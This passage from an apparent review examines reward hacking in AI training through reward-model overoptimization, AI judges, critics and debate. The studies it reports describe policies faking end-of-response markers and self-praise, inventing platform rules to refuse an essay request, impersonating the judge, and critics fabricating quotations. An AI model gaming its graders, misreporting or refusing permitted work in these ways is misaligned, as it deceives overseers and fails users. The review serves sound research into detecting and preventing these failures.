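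*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers weaker support from a different setting. After the model was trained on human feedback, evaluators gave more than 80 per cent of its replies the top rating. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading. The experiment measured misleading language, so we can't infer from it how many more false claims a careful rater would have accepted.

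### Training too hard against a frozen reward model

Even if raters never made a mistake, a policy could exploit the reward model that stands in for them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by replacing human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores served as the gold label. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, most of which the researchers used to train smaller reward models. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked both the smaller models' scores and the gold scores.

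They expressed the amount of optimization as a distance, *d*. This is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for different outputs have moved from where they started. Two formulas described the gold score, *R*, with the untrained policy at zero:

- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)
- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

In best-of-n sampling, the policy doesn't change. It produces *n* answers, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to the policy producing outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well after extra length has stopped helping.

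α and β vary with the reward model. The following reinforcement learning curve uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.4, and natural logarithms.

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 149 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The gold score peaks where log d equals α/β − 1, which here is a distance of about 4.5. It falls back to zero at 12.2, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training. The frozen reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who looks only at that score cannot see when the gold score has peaked.

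This is a blind spot in the reward model rather than influence on the raters. Larger reward models had smaller blind spots. Training on more comparisons generally helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models did barely better than chance. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more, but Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes.

They also calculated how much fresh ratings would help. If a developer splits the same distance into *k* rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by βd log k. With the invented values and a distance of 12.2, four rounds would raise the score from zero to about 6.8.

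This calculation supports Silver and Sutton's view that continuing feedback can correct a flawed target, but it rests on generous assumptions, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. It assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first. Their setup also leaves out mistaken labels, as they acknowledge, so the fresh labels are always right. If a policy has learned to mislead the raters, their new ratings will pass the same error to the next reward model. Gao and colleagues also warn that the formulas may fail for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

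Some later methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but this doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more ratings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove, for a simplified model in which the quality of each possible reply is an independent draw from a bell curve, that the achievable gain grows roughly as

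√min(log M, K)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. No way of using the comparisons can do better than this, apart from a constant factor. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization has nothing reliable to work with.

They tested the dependence on M using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human raters. The formula fitted well, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Their datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and in the idealized formula that 500-fold increase raises the possible gain by only about 40 per cent. Buying more ratings of the same kind is therefore an expensive way to make a reward model safe to optimize against. As in the older study, no humans gave ratings, so the result concerns how much information ratings contain, not whether a policy can sway the raters.

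### Unstable judgements

Human ratings may carry less information than was assumed in these experiments. Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI replies and explain their choices. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91 per cent of these swaps. One participant had chosen a reply that explained how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer. When shown the rejected reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

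The test suggests that people are not firmly committed to their judgements of replies, so they should be easier to sway. It does not show that participants' first judgements were wrong, because the swap came after they had chosen, when they could no longer see the two replies side by side.

Routine checks may not reveal the problem. Wu flipped some of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained new reward models. Flipping a tenth of them lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. When Wu flipped half, which leaves no information in the labels, using the reward model to choose the best of many replies worked no better than choosing at random. The reward model's scores for the chosen replies still rose as the number of replies to choose from grew.

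Some raters' errors are not random, so they don't tend to cancel out as random errors would. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistent raters lean in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

### Raters who use AI

When a rater asks a chatbot which reply is better, the developer unknowingly gets an AI system's judgement instead of a person's. That chatbot may be closely related to the policy in training.

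Some paid raters have used AI to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. One said companies let people go for using AI "all the time", and another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be the resulting termination letter. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, said its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst.

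These accounts are anonymous and don't establish how common the practice is. In an older study, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL paid 44 gig workers to summarize medical research papers and estimated that 33 to 46 per cent used tools like ChatGPT, according to the trade publication Outsource Accelerator. The rate could be lower for raters who only choose between two replies, because AI saves less effort on that than on a summary. Raters who also have to write critiques face much the same temptation as the summarizers.

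Some developers openly include AI in the rating process. The guideline for human annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models from human and AI judgements, covered the use of language models and web search. These tools can help a rater catch a false claim, but using a language model also makes the verdict depend partly on any errors that model shares with the policy.

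Unauthorized AI use is hard to catch. An internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers not to trust AI-detection software and not to reveal what made them suspicious. They look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and work finished too quickly. When a rater only chooses between two replies, there is no wording to inspect, so reviewers can check only the speed. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a check that doesn't depend on style. It scores workers on the information their answers add beyond what a language model could have supplied, so copying a model's answers doesn't raise their score.

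## AI models as judges

A developer who doesn't want to pay raters can have a language model do all the rating. An AI judge can score thousands of outputs an hour, including kinds of work that no simple program can check, such as medical advice or short stories.

### How a judge produces a score

The developer writes a prompt containing the task, the policy's output and instructions for grading. The judge, a language model, reads the prompt and assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the developer turns those probabilities into a reward. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) asked each judge whether a solution's final answer was correct and based the reward on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No". *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had judges grade from 0 to 9 and used the average grade,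 weighted by probability. If a judge puts 60 per cent on an 8 and 40 per cent on a 7, the reward is 7.6. Some judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. Others compare two outputs or go through a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular task.

If the correct answer is known, the developer can put it in the judge's prompt. The judge then only has to decide whether the system's answer matches it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which a hand-written matching rule may treat as different answers.

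Without a reference answer, the judge has to assess correctness from the output alone. It could solve the problem or check every step, but it can also give a verdict without doing either, because a wrong solution can look very much like a right one. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on school maths problems. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote answers, judged them without a reference, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou hid the true answers from the model and used them to measure accuracy. Zhou also kept the model from reasoning at length when it wrote answers, so that it would make many mistakes. During training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while true accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent.

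The judge was capable of doing better, since the same model solved 93 per cent of the problems correctly when Zhou did not show it a proposed answer. Zhou calls the failure anchoring, because the proposed answer biases the verdict in its favour.

The gap between a policy's acceptance rate and its accuracy can't exceed the share of its answers that are wrong. A policy that gets 20 per cent right could have a gap of up to 80 points, and Zhou's policy ended with a gap of about 74. When Zhou let the policy reason step by step on similar problems, it got about 84 per cent right and the gap was about 9 points.

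### Searching a frozen judge for mistakes

Developers usually freeze the judge during training, so the policy can't change it. But the policy can still mislead the judge within a single output, and it can try this on the same judge many thousands of times. A frozen judge will tend to keep accepting a trick that a person might grow suspicious of after falling for it. In experiments reported in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), a small policy produced 76,800 answers for its judge in about five hours on one graphics processor.

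Wang tested how far this search gets by training two small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on school maths against eight judges (0.6 to 8 billion parameters), in twelve pairings. None of the judges received the correct answer. Acceptance rose in all eleven pairings where Wang logged it. Averaged over repeated runs, accuracy on 200 held-out problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any pairing. The smaller model's results before training and after 150 steps show how much depends on the judge.

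| Judge (billions of parameters) | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 (1) | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2 (7) | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1 (8) | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

When Wang rewarded true correctness instead, the smaller policy's accuracy ended at 32 per cent. That policy had little to gain from such short training, so its flat accuracy under the best judge doesn't show that the judge was poor. The larger policy gained 5.4 points when rewarded for true correctness, a larger gain than any judge produced.

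Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training were fooled less. For each judge, Wang estimated the chance that it would score a random right answer above a random wrong one. The correlation between this figure and how deeply the policy eventually fooled the judge was −0.69, but with only twelve pairings, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but size did not reliably predict resistance across families. Training removed 37 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge's initial resistance to wrong answers, compared with 67 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 85 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

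Even the Qwen judge accepted more of the smaller policy's wrong answers, up from 16 per cent to 47 per cent. It also accepted an answer in which the larger policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The answer contains no message to the judge and no odd formatting, so a filter for strange outputs would have missed it.

Kenton and colleagues found that this kind of hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy, but keeping the judge ahead is not enough to prevent it. In Wang's experiments, nearly every judge was at least as large as the policy, and the policies still fooled them. In two comparisons that Wang chose in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was fooled sooner. The data don't establish whether a judge's lead or its own ability matters more. Wang's judges also gave one-word verdicts,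 so they couldn't check the arithmetic before answering.

### Judges that reason before they score

Liu and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps AI judges. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the gold-standard judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its grades. Some of the smaller judges graded immediately, while others learned to reason first by imitating the large model's written reasoning. The researchers then trained policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the smaller judges on general requests, and had the large model grade the results.

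When the judges didn't reason, most policies eventually earned the top grade of 9 from their own judge, while their grades from the large model fell. Bigger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, generally only delayed this.

The large model's grades kept rising for policies trained against reasoning judges, most steeply after 700 to 1,000 training steps. But the outputs showed that reasoning had not solved the problem. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, the policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B refused and cited a platform rule against such essays. It had made up the rule to fit the request. It also inserted a marker suggesting that its response had ended, followed by an assessment that praised the refusal. The policy used this strategy consistently across the 100 examples that the researchers inspected.

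The strategy also worked on a judge not used in training. In Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6 per cent on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 per cent. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of outputs, scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on hard prompts, close to OpenAI o3's 92.4 and 86.8 per cent. This policy added requirements to the user's request and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the additions as the user's own, which put the competing response at a disadvantage.

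These outputs contain text about how to grade them, so they are closer to persuading the judge than to exploiting a simple blind spot. Liu and colleagues rewrote the large model's instructions to target this strategy, but the model still failed to detect it. The large model was the gold-standard judge, yet its labels were unreliable, and only people reading the outputs discovered the failure.

The policies fooled other judges only when the small reasoning judges they were trained against had learned from the large model's reasoning. Otherwise, they fooled only their own judge. A judge that imitates another model's reasoning may also pick up its weaknesses, so a policy that fools one can fool both. This can't fully explain the result, because the policies also fooled GPT-4.1, which the small judges did not imitate. The result also varied with the policy, as those trained from Qwen models scored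 lower on the benchmark.

### Which loophole a policy finds first

Lyu and colleagues asked whether a developer could predict which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit. They studied 14 kinds of response that don't attempt the problem, including stray symbols, unsupported claims to be correct, and text written as instructions to the grader. The judges' prompts included the correct answer, which should make such responses easy to reject, but several judges accepted some of them on most problems.

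A flaw can affect training only if the policy produces the pattern and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates by the number of answers in a training step to get the pattern's exposure:

exposure = answers per step × rate of producing the pattern × rate of accepting it

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. If 2 per cent of them contain pattern A and the judge wrongly accepts 61 per cent of those, it rewards pattern A about 3.1 times per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.61). If 1 per cent contain pattern B and the judge wrongly accepts 90 per cent of those, it rewards pattern B about 2.3 times per step. The policy should learn to exploit pattern A first, although a test of the judge alone would rank pattern B as the more serious flaw.

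The researchers ran this contest twice, planting the two patterns in 2 and 1 per cent of the examples used to prepare the policy. The policies then produced the patterns at somewhat different rates. Exposures were about 3.3 and 3.4 for the 61 per cent pattern and 1.4 and 0.9 for the other. The 61 per cent pattern, which had the higher exposure, took hold first both times, at steps 50 and 60.

The main experiment comprised 36 runs with seven judges. In 12 of the runs, the policy exploited a flaw, and the first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of the 12 runs and was the one the policy produced most often in only 2. The number of steps until exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to a pattern's exposure. The acceptance rate alone was nearly as good as exposure at predicting whether a policy would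 exploit a given pattern at all.

Exposure describes the start of training, so it doesn't predict what happens later. In one of the two contests, the pattern with the 90 per cent acceptance rate eventually replaced the early winner. Once most answers in a group contain an exploit, the policy gains only by switching to an exploit that the judge accepts more often.

Before the researchers planted any of the 14 patterns, only 19 of 174,760 responses matched one, and policies without planted patterns exploited none of them within 300 steps. The study therefore shows which loophole comes to dominate once a policy produces several, but gives little evidence of how often policies find such loopholes unaided. It used only one policy model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one may produce patterns that nobody has thought to test.

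### Why hard prompts make exploitation likelier

With the group-relative method, the value of a reward depends on how many other answers in the group also earned one. An exploit's reward is worth about +2.6 if it is the only accepted answer among eight, but only about +0.6 if six of the eight are accepted. On a hard problem, the policy's honest attempts mostly fail, so the reward for an accepted exploit is worth more.

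Lyu and colleagues compared hard problems, which the policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, with easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. Early in training, the three judges with exploitable flaws accepted about a fifth of answers to the hard problems and nearly two-thirds of answers to the easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems. In 7 of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, exploitation occurred only in the run on hard problems, and in no pair did it occur only in the run on easy ones.

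Zhou's limit on the gap gives another reason, which applies to ordinary wrong answers as well as empty ones. A policy makes more mistakes on hard problems, so a judge has more chances to accept a wrong answer. This is awkward for developers because the policy has the most to learn from problems it usually gets wrong.

### Judges that favour their own kind

A judge may also prefer answers from itself or from related models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average. The preference persisted with and without a rubric, and naming the models reduced it by only about 0.09 positions.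 It was roughly half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

Other studies find that the preference extends to related or similar models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found a positive preference in 9 of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that behave like them.

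Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the measured bias arises because a judge that can't answer a question correctly often can't grade it either, so it may choose its own wrong answer by mistake. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the judge still chose it. On average, the judge's uncertainty about the correct answer accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that earlier methods measured, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained: on a set of general requests, for example, Gemma-2-9B favoured its own inferior answers 23 points more than comparable answers from others.

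The two findings are compatible. Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges ranked the same answer, so the preference can't be explained by the answer being better. But a judge can favour its own answer without recognizing it. If a model has learned that an unsafe dose is safe, it will recommend that dose and approve any answer that recommends it. Because naming the models did not strengthen the preference, shared knowledge or style seems a more likely cause than recognition.

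Whatever the cause, a judge used in training is unlikely to correct errors it shares with the policy. Choosing an unrelated judge does not remove this risk. When Zhou trained a Qwen policy against a Llama judge, the judge's acceptance rate still ended about 40 points above the policy's accuracy.

### Repairs that hold up under training

Developers usually choose a judge by testing it on a fixed set of outputs, but the results are a poor guide to how well the judge will resist exploitation by a policy. Huang and colleagues trained a judge to compare maths answers with a reference. Training made the judge more accurate on a fixed test, but a policy hacked it. The untrained version helped to raise the policy's maths scores by 2.3 points over a rule-based checker. Lyu and colleagues tested the same two judges on hard problems, and policies exploited the more accurate one (97.9 per cent on a fixed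 test) in all three runs and the other (93.3 per cent) in one run of three. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a judge that didn't reason agreed with the large model slightly more closely than a smaller reasoning judge did, yet only the reasoning judge produced policies that the large model rated highly.

A stronger judge helps more reliably. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. They measured how often a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected the credit a policy had newly earned on rubric criteria. With the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not grow. Both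 judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a criterion, in nearly the same proportions.

Even a strong judge can't enforce criteria that the rubric leaves out. When Mahmoud and colleagues had strong judges compare whole answers without the rubric, the judges preferred the answers the model gave before training. Its answers after training covered more points but were less accurate, relevant and concise.

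Patching a known loophole has a mixed record. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a test environment for AI agents, reports that an agent learned to overwhelm a judge by inserting increasingly complex code into its actions. Adding a style check stopped this. Lyu and colleagues automatically rejected the winning pattern in two of their runs, but the policy exploited a different pattern only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Liu and colleagues found that giving rubrics to non-reasoning judges improved the judges' scores on a fixed test but did not prevent reward hacking.

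Giving the judge a narrower task looks more promising. Huang and colleagues found that judges that wrote out their reasoning were easy to fool with meaningless text, while judges trained only to output whether an answer matches a reference answer were much more robust. A training run that used one of these robust judges as its reward showed no sign of hacking. Another, with only half a billion parameters, was not hacked in any of the runs by Lyu and colleagues. The task differs from those where reasoning judges produced better policies, which would explain the apparent conflict between the findings. Comparing two short answers takes little reasoning, and written reasoning gives the policy more to disrupt. The robust judges need a reference answer, so they can't grade essays.

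Developers can also change how the policy learns. A common safeguard, the KL penalty, discourages the policy from moving away from its starting behaviour. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a penalty that steers training away from behaviour whose reward would change sharply if the policy's parameters changed slightly, on the theory that this sensitivity often comes from errors in the reward. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths, using a judge of the same size that had the correct answers.

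| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% |
| AI judge, no safeguard | 1.9% |
| AI judge, KL penalty | 55.5% |
| AI judge, gradient penalty | 67.8% |
| Rule-based reward, gradient penalty | 75.7% |

The gradient penalty undid most of the damage caused by the bad judge. But it works against narrow errors, and the researchers warn that it could lead a policy towards errors that cover a broad range of answers, which may well include plausible wrong solutions. The KL penalty did not prevent hacking in the study by Liu and colleagues, so success with one judge and task may not carry over to another.

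A developer can also make a reward model harder to fool by training it on outputs designed to fool it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained with these hardened reward models stayed closer to their starting behaviour and produced responses that an AI judge preferred. An AI judge's preference is weaker evidence of improvement than a check against correct answers.

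Zhou addresses anchoring by making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it is judging. The judge then accepted only 1.2 per cent of the wrong answers from a policy that had learned to fool it, although it could see the policy's answer throughout. When the judge was only told to recompute the answer for itself, it accepted 71.9 per cent.

That test used outputs from a finished policy. Zhou then used a stricter version as the training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted the answer only if it matched exactly. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. A separate set of runs with a Gemma policy also showed no inflation, whereas an ordinary judge had produced inflation in three of five runs. However, training with the stricter reward did not make the policy much more accurate in Zhou's main experiment.

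The method needs a final answer that a program can match and a judge that can solve the problem. A wrong answer gets through only if the judge makes the same mistake, so a judge that solves 93 per cent of problems lets few wrong answers through. On programming problems, the researcher had the judge write its own solution first. This helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. A judge that can't solve the task needs other help finding the flaw, such as a second model that argues against the answer.

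## Critique models that help a weaker evaluator

A critique model, or critic, reads another model's output and writes down what it finds wrong. An evaluator, either a person or a weaker model, then uses those criticisms to judge the output. This helps if checking an alleged flaw is easier than finding one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Python function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checks whether a file's path begins with those characters, which looks reasonable. The critic pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. An evaluator who had missed this could confirm it in seconds by thinking of "/safedir2".

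### What a critic is rewarded for

The simplest critique models imitate critiques written by people. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) collected human-written critiques of summaries and trained a model to produce similar ones (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*).

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI instead used ratings to train their critic, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written and described the bug. They then rated several criticisms of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train the critic through a reward model. Because the contractors had planted the bug, they could tell whether a criticism had caught it and didn't have to go by how convincing it sounded. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

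Some newer systems check the critic's claims more strictly. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a critic of mathematical proofs whose reward depends on how closely the errors it reports match those experts marked, and includes a check for invented errors. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a second check on the critic's claims greatly reduced the number of flaws it invented.

These methods need a way to establish which flaws are real. Without one, a developer can reward the critic whenever the evaluator agrees with it. This approach can be used on any task, but it gives the critic the same incentive as the policy, because both earn reward by convincing the evaluator, whether or not they are right.

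### Critics for human raters

Saunders and colleagues asked people to list every flaw in a summary of a long passage. Those who saw eight model-written criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws, most of them minor. In some summaries, the writer had deliberately hidden a misleading flaw. People found these flaws 45 per cent of the time with the criticisms and 27 per cent without them.

Assisted people might have accepted whatever the critic suggested. To check, the researchers asked the writers of the misleading summaries which criticisms were valid. The writers approved 71 per cent of the criticisms from assisted people and 73 per cent of those from unassisted people, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

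The contractors compared with CriticGPT had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did, but it also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints. When contractors started from CriticGPT's draft, their reviews were more thorough than those they wrote alone. These assisted reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's, but they contained fewer invented bugs. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, so they mainly helped by filtering out false alarms.

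Two sources describe one widely quoted result differently, so it is uncertain what the model-written criticisms were compared with. McAleese and colleagues report in their abstract that raters preferred model-written criticisms to human ones in 63 per cent of cases with naturally occurring bugs. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* gives the same figure for how often CriticGPT's criticisms were preferred to ChatGPT's.

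The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the criticism and reviewed the answer, and in 24 per cent of cases they lowered the rating substantially because of the problem. Without a critic, second raters lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably makes the critic look more useful than it is, because the 24 per cent seems to cover only answers that the critic had already faulted. The criticism itself may also have persuaded some reviewers to give lower ratings.

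McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but they did not train one on the assisted ratings, which would have been expensive. They also warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own.

The trade-off between missed and invented bugs persists in newer models. According to a talk on code review, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, GPT-5 reports a great many issues when asked for all of them, but it also raises more false alarms. When asked only for serious bugs, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more bugs.

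### When raters defer to the assistant

Raters who see a verdict with fluent reasons may stop judging for themselves. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of help cause this. Paid raters had help from an AI fact-checker as they checked the accuracy of sentences from Gemini, Google's chatbot. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

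When the fact-checker was right, unassisted raters were correct 71 per cent of the time, and raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were correct 86 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, raters who saw all three were significantly less accurate than unassisted raters. Raters who saw only search results and quotations were correct 79 per cent of the time when the fact-checker was right, and did no worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

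As raters gained practice, their unassisted accuracy rose, and by a later round the quotations no longer helped. Showing raters the fact-checker's full output with its confidence now lowered their overall accuracy.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found that showing raters a model's answers made them much worse at correcting its mistakes on tasks such as recognizing deception and unsafe plans. Panels of three unassisted raters were right on 36.7 per cent of the items that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. Panels that saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, were right on only 20.6 per cent of them. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent, because the assisted panels did better where Sonnet was right. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore miss the decline.

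Shi and colleagues compared the groups observationally, so something other than the assistance may explain part of the drop. But *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports similar behaviour. On questions where the AI had low confidence, participants adopted 77 per cent of its correct suggestions and 61 per cent of its incorrect ones.

The assistants in these studies mostly suggested answers or gave verdicts, whereas a critic looks for flaws. The risk still applies to critics, because a rater can accept the verdict "this output is wrong" without checking it.

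Evaluators may defer less to a model when they hear arguments for both sides. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave some participants a model's arguments for both possible answers to a question. This improved accuracy where the model was wrong but brought no overall advantage. In a second study, participants became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

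In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. When a single copy argued for an answer assigned to it, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, but it also finished higher.

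Results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues also showed their raters opposing arguments, which neither helped nor misled them.

### Google DeepMind's debate training

Those experiments tested debate on models that were not learning from the result. Training is a harder test because both sides can search for whatever sways the judge. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate during training on competition-style maths problems.

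A generator writes a solution, and a critic then argues against it. Both are the same version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with different prompts, so every update changes both. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the exchange and decides whether the final answer is correct. This judge stays frozen throughout training.

The judge evaluates each exchange eight times. The generator's reward, *r*, is the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both can also lose reward for breaking rules on format or length. These rewards don't depend on the true answers, which are used only to measure accuracy.

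Kenton and colleagues compared this with training against the judge alone and with training on the true answers.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Training on true answers beat training on the judge alone by 4.7 points. The critic added 2.1 points, about 45 per cent of that gap. This percentage is uncertain because the true-answer result comes from a single run, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty that debate reached a higher peak.

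The critic helped more after accuracy had peaked. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The generator began to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic, and by 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them. With a critic, this behaviour did not appear, the judge stayed much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer who used a critic but lacked the true answers would therefore not need to stop training at just the right moment.

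The critic's standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution, so training did not make it honest, and by late training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It learned to point out steps the generator had skipped, but also to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

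In their account of the work, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind accept some of this. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth. When they deploy the model, they keep only the generator's first answer, so the critic's lies would not reach users. But the lies can still do harm in training if they lead the judge to punish good solutions.

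In preliminary experiments without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms, which exploited the judge's preference for length. It won almost every debate, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented the collapse, though they may leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think that, with current models, debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

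The critic also behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with a critic. But the generator's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

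It is unclear whether the critic must learn alongside the generator. In DeepMind's preliminary tests, frozen critics did no better than no critic. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) used selection instead of training. From up to 20 attempts at each of ten programming problems, they selected the one the judge rated highest. This lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed the effect. Selecting the most effective criticisms as well brought no significant further gain. The study was small, and selection puts much less pressure on a judge than training does.

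### Critics that learned to fool the judge

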